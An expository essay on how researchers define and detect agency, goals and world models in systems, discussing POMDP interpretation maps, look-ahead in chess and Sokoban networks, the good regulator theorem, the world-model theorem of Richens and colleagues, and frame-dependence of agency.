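Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine a system's internal mechanism. They assume that the investigator already knows how the system's internal state changes with each input, which they admit is a strong assumption. They then ask whether this mechanism is consistent with a particular set of beliefs and goals, whereas Orseau and colleagues asked whether goals or mechanisms predict behaviour better.

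The part about beliefs comes from *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021). An *interpretation map* ψ assigns to every internal state m of a machine a belief about the hidden state of some imagined world. When an input i takes the machine from m to m′, the belief for m′ must be the one that Bayes' rule gives when the belief for m is updated on observing i.

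Biehl and Virgo add actions and goals by supplying a whole POMDP, including its rewards. If ω(m) is the machine's action in state m and π* is the POMDP's optimal policy, the two conditions are

ψ(m′) = the Bayesian update of ψ(m) after action ω(m) and input i,

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

The machine never observes the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

In a simple case with two hidden states, some cheese is behind either the left or the right door and stays there. At each step, a mouse smells cheese from one side, which is the correct side two thirds of the time. The mouse's only internal state is a counter n, which starts at 0, goes up by 1 for a smell from the left and down by 1 for a smell from the right. The mouse faces the left door if n is positive and the right door otherwise.

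Let the belief that the cheese is on the left be 2ⁿ/(1 + 2ⁿ). At n = 2 this is 4/5. If the next smell comes from the left, Bayes' rule gives

(4/5 · 2/3) / (4/5 · 2/3 + 1/5 · 1/3) = 8/9.

The counter is now at 3, and 2³/(1 + 2³) is also 8/9. The match holds for every n, because each smell from the left doubles the odds and each smell from the right halves them.

Let the reward be 1 when the mouse faces the door with the cheese and 0 otherwise. Facing a door doesn't move the cheese or affect the smells, so the optimal policy is to face the more likely door. The counter does this, and at n = 0 the doors are equally likely, so either choice is optimal. Both conditions hold, so on Biehl and Virgo's definition the mouse, together with this interpretation, is an agent that has beliefs about the cheese and has the goal of facing it.

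Other interpretations fit the same counter. If smells in the POMDP are correct 90% of the time, the belief at n = 2 is 81/82 instead of 4/5, and the interpretation is still consistent. In a stranger interpretation, smells come from the *wrong* side two thirds of the time. A positive count is then evidence that the cheese is on the right, so the mouse is facing the door that is probably empty, which is optimal if the reward is for facing the empty door. The same counter can therefore be interpreted as having the opposite belief and goal.

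Virgo and colleagues use a similar counter as an example in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025). They accept that a system's internal dynamics can't determine which interpretation is correct, and they treat the choice of map as the observer's, not the system's. They leave open whether something outside the system could determine the correct interpretation, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected for, which would again bring in how the system was created.

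The criterion also doesn't require the beliefs to be true, which is an advantage because a useful account of belief has to allow for mistakes. The counter remains consistent even if someone removes the cheese and releases smells at random. By contrast, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model compares a network's activations with the actual state of the world.

But the updates must be exact. A real counter has a largest value, and once it reaches that value, another smell from the left can't raise it, even though the belief should rise. Noise is a bigger problem. Virgo and colleagues show that a machine with finitely many states has only trivial interpretations if any input could take it from any state to any other, however rarely. Trained networks are at best approximate reasoners, so the definition would need an approximate version to apply to them, and Biehl and Virgo don't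 cover approximate inference.

Their example is a POMDP by Edward Sondik, in which actions also affect the hidden state. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which the map interprets as the probability of the first of two hidden states. From 0.5, one of the inputs takes the machine to 0.648, as Bayes' rule requires. They call the payoffs rewards, but the machine's policy is optimal only if the payoffs are costs, which Sondik's paper is about. The machine's states and actions are the same either way, so the only mistake is in the goal attributed to it.

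A thermostat meets both conditions without any reference to its designer. Its "on" state can represent certainty that the room is cold, and its "off" state certainty that the room is warm. The corresponding POMDP has a sensor that is never wrong and a reward for heating the room when it is cold and leaving the heat off when it is warm. The tic-tac-toe table also meets the conditions if its internal state is the position it has just read, because the belief is then certain and the stored move is optimal. A lookup table can therefore still count as an agent under a criterion that refers to internal states.

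### Whether agent-like behaviour needs agent-like parts

Lookup tables may cause trouble only because nobody has limited their size. A table that covered every possible maze would be enormous, but a program that finds paths through mazes can fit on a page. The *agent structure problem* asks whether a short enough program that behaves like an agent must also have parts like an agent's. These might include a model of the world, a way to rank outcomes and a procedure that uses both to choose actions.

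The researcher Scott Garrabrant raised this question in 2019, and Altair took it up again in 2024. *My research agenda in agent foundations* explains the intuition behind it. A process that succeeds in a wide range of worlds seems to need a model of which world it is in to choose its actions. Altair lists proving this as an open problem.

A limit on size does exclude many lookup tables. A chess network with 109 million parameters, at 32 bits each, contains about 3.5 billion bits. Naming a move by its starting and ending squares takes 12 bits, so the network could store moves for only about 290 million positions, even if it needed no space to record which position each move belongs to. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, so a network that plays well in unfamiliar ones must be doing something other than looking up stored moves.

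A network could choose good moves without planning. It could combine thousands of rules of thumb, as Othello-GPT seems to do to some extent, and nobody knows in general how well a collection of rules can perform without planning. A short program could also work out the best move for every position in advance, store the results and then only look them up during play. This program would contain a planner, but the planner would finish running before the game began.

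A proof would also need a definition of "contains a planner" strict enough to exclude far-fetched readings of the program. Some theorems derive a world model from good performance, but a world model is only one part of a planner, and a system could have one without anything that ranks outcomes.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The general question remains open, but researchers can look for planning in particular networks. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program searches explicitly through possible moves, but they used only the network, which processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability. On its own, the network has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

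The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They removed puzzles that Leela's network got wrong and puzzles that a weaker network could solve, because simple rules might be enough for the latter, which left 22,500. In a typical puzzle, the player makes the first move, the opponent replies with the second, and the player then makes a decisive third move. The researchers tested whether Leela's network uses information about the third move when it chooses the first.

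Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could intervene on one square at a time. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board on which Leela's network preferred a different move but the weaker network barely changed its output. They ran Leela's network on the original board and replaced the activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board. If the network then gave the correct move a much lower probability, the original activations at that square contained information it needed.

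In the tenth layer, doing this to the square where the *third* move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Leaving out the square where the first move lands and the square that had been altered, the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

They also found a component that often passes information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. The component has 4,096 connections between pairs of squares. In over 10% of the puzzles, removing only the connection from the third move's square to the first's reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Removing all the other connections at once had much less effect. A simple probe, given the square where the first move would land, predicted where the third would land with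 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

The interventions provide good evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles, but the puzzles are unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. The results were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, which they would call search.

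A network can also represent the correct line of play and still make the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats their tests on puzzles that it describes as forgotten, to find out whether look-ahead had failed or had worked normally and been overridden. It concludes that learned priors override look-ahead. Someone who found the plan and assumed that the network would follow it would have predicted the wrong move.

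### Plans in a Sokoban network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning in a fuller sense, which required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Their network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has no built-in model of the game and learned by reinforcement learning from 250 million steps of play.

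They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes used only the network's 32 activations for that square in a given layer. These probes did far better than probes that read the board directly, so the network had apparently computed its future route and not just copied the input. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

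These paths developed as the network ran, and seemed to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. Sometimes the network first represented a short, blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the probes predicted more accurately what it would later do.

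For the causal test, they built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

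| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for the random vectors had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five sets, so the comparison for boxes in the first layer is weak. The other differences are large enough to suggest that the network acts on the routes that the probes decode.

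Evaluation has the least support of the three requirements. The evidence for it is mostly examples in which the network drops a bad route for a better one. A planner would do this, but a rule that gradually erases paths leading into walls might produce some of the same examples without comparing consequences.

### From a plan to a goal

Neither experiment tried to discover the network's goal. Jenner and colleagues looked for the winning line of play, which they already knew from the puzzle, and Bush and colleagues looked for routes to targets visible on the board. A plan identifies a goal only when different goals would lead to different plans. In the maze network's training mazes, a planner heading for the cheese and one heading for the top-right corner would have planned nearly the same route, so even a perfect probe for routes could not have distinguished them.

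The Sokoban interventions changed the network's route, but it still put every box on a target. They left intact whatever makes the network finish the level, and did not locate it. To find it, the researchers would need to change something else in the activations and see the network competently push the boxes to a different set of squares. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention-based tests with this kind of aim, to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal.

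The Sokoban network may not have a separate mechanism for its goal. It was trained only to put boxes on targets, so nothing in training favored separating the goal from the procedure for reaching it. The goal could be spread through the rules that extend and erase paths, in which case an investigator could not replace it separately.

The Sokoban network also shows that mechanism-based criteria can give opposite results. It seems to plan, but if a push to the right started moving boxes to the left, its fixed parameters would probably keep producing plans for the old game, so it would fail Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. A thermostat and its designer, taken together, pass that test, although the thermostat doesn't plan.

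## The view that competent behaviour requires a world model

If every system that performs well enough must contain a world model, an investigator can attribute one to a network by measuring its performance, without looking inside it. Several researchers have tried to prove theorems of this kind. The intuition, according to the wiki article *World model*, is that an agent can't robustly achieve goals unless it can predict the results of the actions it is considering. The hard part is defining "model" and "contain" so that the theorem is both true and informative.

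### The good regulator theorem

The oldest such theorem comes from a 1970 paper by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* reports that the paper has more than 1,700 citations and that people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

In their setup, a regulator picks an action R, which together with the system's state S determines an outcome Z. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising the entropy of Z. Suppose the weather is cold or mild with equal probability, and a controller can turn on a heater. The room is comfortable if the heater is on in cold weather or off in mild weather. Otherwise it is too cold or too hot. A controller that never turns the heater on produces two equally likely outcomes, so the entropy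 is 1 bit. A controller that turns it on only in cold weather always makes the room comfortable, so the entropy is 0.

Conant and Ashby show that the best regulator never lets one state of the system lead to two different outcomes. If it did, it could reduce the entropy of the outcomes by always producing whichever of the two was more common overall. Any randomness left in its actions makes no difference to the outcome, so the simplest of the best regulators has none. Its action is then a function of the system's state, R = f(S), which is all they mean by calling it a model.

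In his 2021 essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth calls the paper's title and summary extremely misleading. The function f can be very simple even if the system is complex. It could just copy S, or give the same action for every state. The proof also assumes that the regulator receives the state S directly, so it has nothing to infer. Wentworth shows that the theorem still holds if the regulator receives only some data from which S could be inferred, but even then the best regulator is only *equivalent* to one that first infers S and then acts on it. For example, the heater controller could be a wire from an outdoor thermometer to a switch. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial.

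### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth changes the task so that the regulator has to remember something. It receives data X and stores a summary M. It then receives more data Y, which determines which of many decisions it faces, and must decide using only M and Y. Suppose the regulator always decides optimally, stores as little information as possible, and could face a wide enough range of decisions. Wentworth proves that M must be equivalent to P(S | X), the probability of each state of the system given X.

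The mouse that counts smells of cheese shows why. When its counter is at n, the odds that the cheese is on the left are 2ⁿ to 1. Suppose the mouse has to wait overnight, and learns in the morning that it will get one piece for finding the cheese on the left but k pieces for finding it on the right. It should go left if 2ⁿ is greater than k. When k is 3, a mouse with odds of 4 to 1 should go left and a mouse with odds of 2 to 1 should go right, so the mouse's memory has to distinguish these cases. For any two different odds, there is a value of k at which the mouse should choose differently, so it has to remember the odds exactly. It doesn't have to remember the order of the smells, so the smallest sufficient memory is n, or something equivalent to n.

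If k were always 1, the mouse would only need to remember which side was ahead. It needs the full odds because it doesn't know what decision it will face.

This version does put a model inside the regulator, but only because the regulator has to economise on memory. A mouse with plenty of memory could store the whole list of smells and calculate the odds in the morning. The theorem also assumes perfect decisions and the smallest possible memory, and trained networks generally have neither.

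### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* makes much weaker assumptions. An observer chooses a *good set*, which contains the acceptable combinations of states of the agent and its environment, such as all those in which a room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a *regulating set*, a non-empty part of the good set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The theorem states that an observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. These beliefs only separate possible states from impossible ones, without assigning probabilities.

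The beliefs depend on which regulating set the observer picks. Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step, a thermostat turns the heater on if the room is below 22 °C and off otherwise. One regulating set contains only "on at 21" and "off at 22", which alternate forever, so the observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 21 °C and "off" as the belief that it is at 22 °C. The largest regulating set includes "on" at every whole temperature from 19 to 24 and "off" at every one from 20 to 25, so an observer who picks it can attribute only very weak beliefs about the temperature to the same thermostat.

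The model can even be trivial. If a heater that is always on happens to keep a room in the right temperature range, it has one internal state and one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues use this possibility to explain the simple artificial creatures that seem to do their tasks without any model. They don't consider the observer's attributions arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system. But if the model can be this trivial, we can't conclude that a system has a model worth looking for just because it regulates something well.

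### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) derive a much more informative model by assuming a much broader kind of competence. By "world model" they mean an estimate of the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) with bounded error. They present their result as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal one.

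They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions. The agent sees the whole state. Its policy is deterministic and takes a goal and the history as input.

The simplest goals are to be in one of a given set of states, or to take a given action in one of them, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n such goals has depth n, and the agent has to achieve them in order. The agent achieves a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot could succeed either by carrying out every step of a repair or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

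Richens and colleagues measure competence with a *regret bound*. For every goal of depth at most n,

P(success | agent) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(success | best possible policy).

An agent with δ = 0 is optimal, and one with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best possible policy. The condition doesn't restrict the agent's architecture or training, and it doesn't require the agent to have consistent preferences.

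Let p be the true probability T(s′ | s, a). The theorem states that the agent's policy determines an estimate p̂ that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any n greater than 1. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore encode accurate probabilities if its regret bound holds for deep enough goals. The error can still be large compared with p when p is tiny, so an agent doesn't have to learn about rare events.

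### Extracting a probability of 0.7

The proof is a procedure for recovering each probability by asking the agent to choose between two goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.7, and that both goals require the agent to pull the lever ten times. The first goal is met if the agent begins with action a and the hatch then opens at most r times. The second is met if the agent begins with a different action, b, and the hatch then opens more than r times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. The investigator repeats the procedure for different values of r.

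| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

An optimal agent switches to "at most" at r = 7, and dividing by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. (Richens and colleagues' pseudocode subtracts a half from r first, which would give 0.65.) An optimal agent switches at the median number of openings, which is always within 1 of ten times the true probability, so the simpler estimate, r/10, is off by at most 0.1.

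Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, getting to the lever and seeing the result, and the first action adds one more. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21, for which the theorem's bound is √(0.42/20), or about 0.14. An agent with δ = 0.5 can choose the less likely goal as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. The bound guarantees an error of at most 0.01 for such an agent only if the goals have a depth of at least 8,401, which means at least 4,200 pulls of the lever. The theorem assumes competence far beyond anything investigators normally test.

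Richens and colleagues also show that short-sighted agents don't need a model of this kind. If every goal concerns only the state immediately after the first action, an agent can be optimal by knowing only which action is best for each goal. If it picks the left lever to open a hatch, this shows only that the left lever is at least as likely to work as the right. Both could work 1% of the time or 99%. Longer goals reveal more because the agent may have to compare different numbers of successes from the same lever.

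*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that simpler questions are enough. The agent only chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. In the lever example, an optimal agent prefers three successes in a row (probability 0.34) to one failure (0.30), but prefers one failure to four successes in a row (0.24). The first choice implies that p³ ≥ 1 − p and the second that p⁴ ≤ 1 − p, so p must be between 0.682 and 0.724.

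### Agents that violate the assumptions

No realistic agent is competent at every goal up to a large depth, so Richens and colleagues tested the extraction procedure on agents that lacked this competence. Their environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with at most 5 possible results for each action in each state. The agents estimated the transition probabilities from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and planned using those estimates. The extraction procedure had access only to the agents' choices.

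At every depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so δ equals 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The procedure still worked fairly well. The table gives the average error in the extracted probabilities over ten agents for each amount of experience.

| Greatest depth used in questions | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
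| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The error also fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's *average* shortfall stayed within 4%. This suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice.

Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 made little difference to the error, probably because the remaining error was in the agents' own estimates. With 10,000 steps, an agent saw each combination of state and action about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability near 0.2 from 100 observations is typically wrong by about 0.03. So the procedure seems to have recovered what the agents had learned. But these agents were built around a world model, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent built without a world model would acquire one.

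### Random policies, hidden states and changed environments

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that act randomly, provided δ is less than ½. With δ = ½, an agent could answer every question by tossing a coin, and its answers would reveal nothing.

The extension to hidden states is stranger, because the bound still holds even if the agent can't distinguish any state from any other. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states. In the lever example, such an agent could wander at random until it had pulled the lever ten times, without knowing when it had done so. It would still need to know how often the lever works to choose its first action well. Cifuentes points out that the agent doesn't need to know the underlying world if the goals refer to observations instead, and that the result might fail if the agent were penalised for taking a long time. Most practical tasks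 have such a penalty.

In an earlier paper, Richens and Everitt (2024) show that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues explain why this requires more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose a switch and a lamp always change together. An agent that pursues various goals in an unchanging room only has to know that they go together. To adapt when someone cuts the wire, the agent also has to know that the switch controls the lamp and not the reverse. Kenton and colleagues require a similar kind of adaptation of an agent, so a system that passed their test over a wide enough range of changes would need a causal model too.

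### Many tasks and a preference for simple functions

These theorems all start from what a system can do, but another proven result depends on how a network learns. Under mild assumptions, networks that learn many tasks at once and prefer functions of low degree recover the hidden variables that generated their data, even when the tasks are complicated functions of those variables. For variables that are either 1 or −1, the degree of a function is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term of its formula.

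A small example shows why the number of tasks matters. Suppose two hidden variables, a and b, are each 1 or −1, so their product ab is 1 when they are the same and −1 when they differ. A network could represent its input as (a, b), (a, ab) or (b, ab), since each pair contains the same information. It has three tasks: report a, report b, and report whether both are −1, given by (1 − a − b + ab)/4.

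With the representation (a, b), these tasks have degrees 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 4. With (a, ab), the network has to calculate b as a · ab, so the degrees are 1, 2 and 2, for a total of 5. The total for (b, ab) is also 5. A network that minimises this total will therefore represent a and b. If it had only the third task, the three representations would tie. If its only task were to report whether a and b differ, it would use a representation that includes ab.

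This approach gives a reason to expect a world model in the network's internal representation, whereas good performance alone does not. But it needs an assumption about what is simple for the network, and recovery of the model is sensitive to the network's architecture. It also recovers only the weaker kind of model, which represents the hidden state but not the effects of actions.

### Whether the extracted model is in the agent

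An agent may not store or use the model that an investigator can extract by asking it questions. Suppose someone replaces the agent at the lever with a program that chooses its first action from a table of eleven entries, one for each r from 0 to 10. The entries for 0 to 6 are "more than" and the others are "at most". After the first action, the program keeps returning to the lever and pulling it, which is optimal for either goal. The procedure extracts 0.7 from this program as easily as from the original agent, but the program doesn't store that number anywhere and reads only one entry at a time.

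Richens and colleagues mostly accept this. They claim to have proved that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it or knows it in any deeper sense. Their main claim is that, in terms of information, learning such a policy is equivalent to learning an accurate model. The table supports this, because whoever filled it in had to know roughly how often the hatch opens, and nobody could get the entries right for every transition by luck. The theorem therefore shows that no agent can be generally competent in an environment whose workings are too hard to learn.

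They go further and argue that the theorem supports the search for world models inside networks, because "the world model must be in there". The information must be in there, but a researcher might not find it with a probe. Criteria based on a network's internal computation, like that of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, require a simple function that reads the model from the activations at one layer. The extraction procedure instead combines the agent's answers to many separate questions. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and the procedure needs a series of questions for each. No theorem so far shows that a network represents more than one of those answers at a time.

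Richens and colleagues see advantages in avoiding activations. Their procedure works even when a company keeps a network's parameters private, and it doesn't use a trained probe, which might itself compute the information attributed to the network. They also suggest that using interventions to establish a world model risks circular reasoning, because expecting a network to respond consistently to an edited model assumes that it already has a causal model. But researchers observed this consistency in the Othello-GPT experiments rather than assuming it, so the objection does not apply to those experiments.

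A better reply to the table is that the shortest way to store its eleven entries is to store the number 7, the point at which they change, which is the estimate of the probability multiplied by ten. A system with limited memory would be under pressure to store something like the model itself, for much the same reason as Wentworth's regulator. Proving this about the parts of a competent program would be progress on the agent structure problem, but Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't do so, because it doesn't limit the size of the agent.

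A follower of Brooks could object to the tasks instead. The agent has to choose between "at most 7" and "more than 7" before it first pulls the lever, so it can't find out by trying. If it could practise first, it could start with no idea of the probability and still learn to make the right choice. Richens and colleagues reply that practice is sometimes too dangerous, and accept that agents will have to learn as they go in environments too complex to model in advance. The theorem is therefore much stronger evidence of a world model in an agent that must succeed at the first attempt than in one that can experiment.

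If the agent has false beliefs, the procedure can recover those instead. Suppose an agent believes that the hatch opens 60% of the time and chooses optimally given that belief. It will switch at r = 6, and the procedure will return 0.6. Richens and colleagues show that the same error bound applies to the agent's own model if its choices are consistent enough with that model. But this version of the result assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't show that the agent has beliefs, only help to find out what they are.

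Both versions also require the investigator to know the goal. Richens and colleagues infer the environment from behaviour and a known goal, which reverses the inference Baker and colleagues made from behaviour and a known environment to a goal. A language model that follows instructions fits the Richens setup reasonably well, because its goal is part of its input. The maze network doesn't, because its only input is a picture of the maze, so nobody can instruct it to pursue a different goal.

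## The view that no single criterion exists

The criteria described so far often give conflicting results for the same system. One explanation is that they are unfinished attempts at a single correct criterion. Another is that words like "agent", "goal" and "world model" each cover several properties that often occur together, so no single condition will define any of these words.

### The comparison with life

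Researchers in agent foundations often say that "we are confused about agency", usually to argue that AI developers should wait for more mathematics. The essay *We are confused about agency* argues that the phrase is probably wrong, and its author, who works in the field, is about 65% confident of this. "Confused" suggests that people lack even the concepts to discuss agency, a position the author roughly attributes to John Wentworth. The author thinks statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already supply most of the concepts, and that agency may simply be complicated in the way that life is.

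Living things have a lot in common. They evolved, they nearly all carry genetic information in DNA, and thermodynamics limits what they can do. But they rely on many different mechanisms, some of them much harder to understand than others. On this view, the same is probably true of agents, which tend to solve common problems in similar ways and face the same hard limits.

The argument is mainly about *bounded* agents, which have limited time and memory. Expected utility theory works well for an ideal agent with unlimited time to think, but a bounded agent has to take shortcuts, and different shortcuts may work better for different tasks. The author therefore sees no reason to expect one elegant theory of bounded agents. *Meta-theory of rationality*, the introduction to the author's series on the subject, also asks how closely three kinds of theory should be connected: theories of how to build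 agents, how to describe them, and how to become a better one.

This view is compatible with all four premises of Wentworth's argument. People may successfully predict the behavior of both a bacterium and a chess network from their goals because each has a regularity that can be stated mathematically, but the two regularities could be different.

Several commenters on *We are confused about agency* disagree. One, Richard, says that researchers who call themselves confused do have a theory, expected utility maximisation, but that its anomalies point to a much better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to expected utility theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that people can't compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Richard compares the researchers to physicists before Einstein who were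 confused about space and time. The essay's author replies that Einstein replaced one elegant theory with another, and that most progress outside physics doesn't look like that.

Another commenter argues that a theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the bounds are relaxed. The author accepts this as a condition on any unified theory but points out that this condition doesn't show that such a theory exists, because very different systems can have the same ideal limit. With unlimited time and memory, a program that searches through moves and a program that looks them up would both play perfect chess, but they have little in common when time and memory are limited.

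Tsvi, another commenter, argues that a large literature is weak evidence of understanding, because biology also had one before Darwin. The author replies that biologists then lacked even partial answers to central questions, such as where species come from, and that the period between Lamarck's partial answer and Darwin's theory was short. But Lamarck published his theory in 1809, fifty years before *On the Origin of Species*. People who lack an important concept often can't tell that they lack it. Tsvi adds that a biologist working after Linnaeus had classified the species could have thought the conceptual work was finished.

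Tsvi also points out that a complicated subject can still have a short theory of its most important parts. A laptop's operating system needs special code for the keyboard, the screen and the wifi, but its principled design makes it far easier to understand than a pile of machine code. Darwin's theory of evolution unified biology in this way, but it didn't settle whether viruses are alive. Researchers could likewise find a unifying theory of agents that doesn't provide a criterion for what counts as an agent.

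The essay does without a sharp definition of agents and calls them an "empirical cluster" of things that share properties such as learning and planning. It counts as agents a dog, an ant swarm, Amazon and a rocket that steers using estimates of its position. It rejects evolution and calls a thermostat a very weak agent at most. These verdicts are reasonable, but they are hard to check without a rule. For example, the essay rates the thermostat below the rocket, though both compare a measurement with a target and correct the difference.

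### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a *reference frame*, a set of decisions about what to count. They take four properties of agency, largely from a 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each requires such a decision.

- *Individuality* means that a boundary separates the system from its surroundings. If a person is holding a stick, we can treat the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. For a learning program built on a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers, and this choice can change which policy is optimal.
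- *Source of action* means that the system starts its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. Kenton and colleagues' causal test for something like this property depends on which variables the investigator includes.
- *Normativity* means that the system has goals. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C wants it to be 20 °C, or that a rock wants to roll downhill. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or a requirement that the goal be useful for explanation.
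- *Adaptivity* means that the system changes its outputs in response to its inputs. A fixed policy is adaptive if any change of action counts, because it acts differently in different states. It isn't adaptive if only a change in the policy counts.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of reference frames, a proof, and a method for choosing frames to future work.

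The comparison with velocity helps show what does and doesn't follow. Suppose a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train that is moving at 30. The passenger's velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Neither answer is more correct, but once we have chosen a frame, the answer isn't up to us. At everyday speeds, a simple rule converts between frames,

v′ = v − u,

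where v is a velocity in the old frame, v′ is the same object's velocity in the new one, and u is the velocity of the new frame relative to the old. Some facts are the same in every frame, such as that the passenger gets one metre closer to the front of the train each second.

For agency, choosing a precise enough frame also fixes the answer. Rules for converting an answer from one frame to another are mostly missing. MacDermott and colleagues proved a few results of this kind, for example that changing the units of a utility function doesn't change the goal-directedness score. But Kenton and colleagues' procedure can find one agent in a coarse causal graph and two in a detailed one, and Abel and colleagues give no general rule for relating such answers.

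Having to choose a frame also doesn't make all frames equally good. A train's velocity relative to the track is the easiest one to use when working out whether it will stop before a barrier. Similarly, some boundaries and goals make a system much easier to predict than others. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that Dennett's view could become a principle for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power, in which case calling the choice "arbitrary" is too strong.

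There can also be physical reasons to draw a boundary in one place rather than another. A commenter on *We are confused about agency* claims that the separation between an agent and its surroundings exists only in people's models. Another replies that the bonds within a chair are much stronger than the bonds between the chair and the floor, so any detailed enough description will include the difference. Information also flows far more freely within a person's brain than between two people's brains. Comparing connections in this way would be less decisive for a language model and the program that runs its commands, because they exchange text at every step.

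*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to the analyst's choice of a level of description, a time horizon and what counts as outside the system. The system is an agent at that level if it can keep itself within safe limits, remains a stable object, and can affect what happens outside. The paper compares systems only under matching choices, and denies that the dependence on these choices makes agency an arbitrary effect of the observer.

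By contrast, *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) favours defining agency by the mechanism that starts an action, partly because an outside observer's attributions may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. Looking at mechanisms reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, as the one-agent and two-agent graphs show.

### Whether a goal is a utility function

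In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), Richard Ngo questions the assumption, shared by many of the criteria, that a utility function can represent a goal. He describes utility functions as "global but shallow", because they typically score every possible outcome using a few simple features. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but may have no idea how to score two flawed cathedrals, or whether a 10% chance of one is better than a 20% chance of the other.

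Ngo proposes that agents have *goal-models*, which represent how they want the world to be, just as world models represent how they think it is. A goal-model is "local but deep" because it describes the ideal in detail but may give little guidance in situations far from it.

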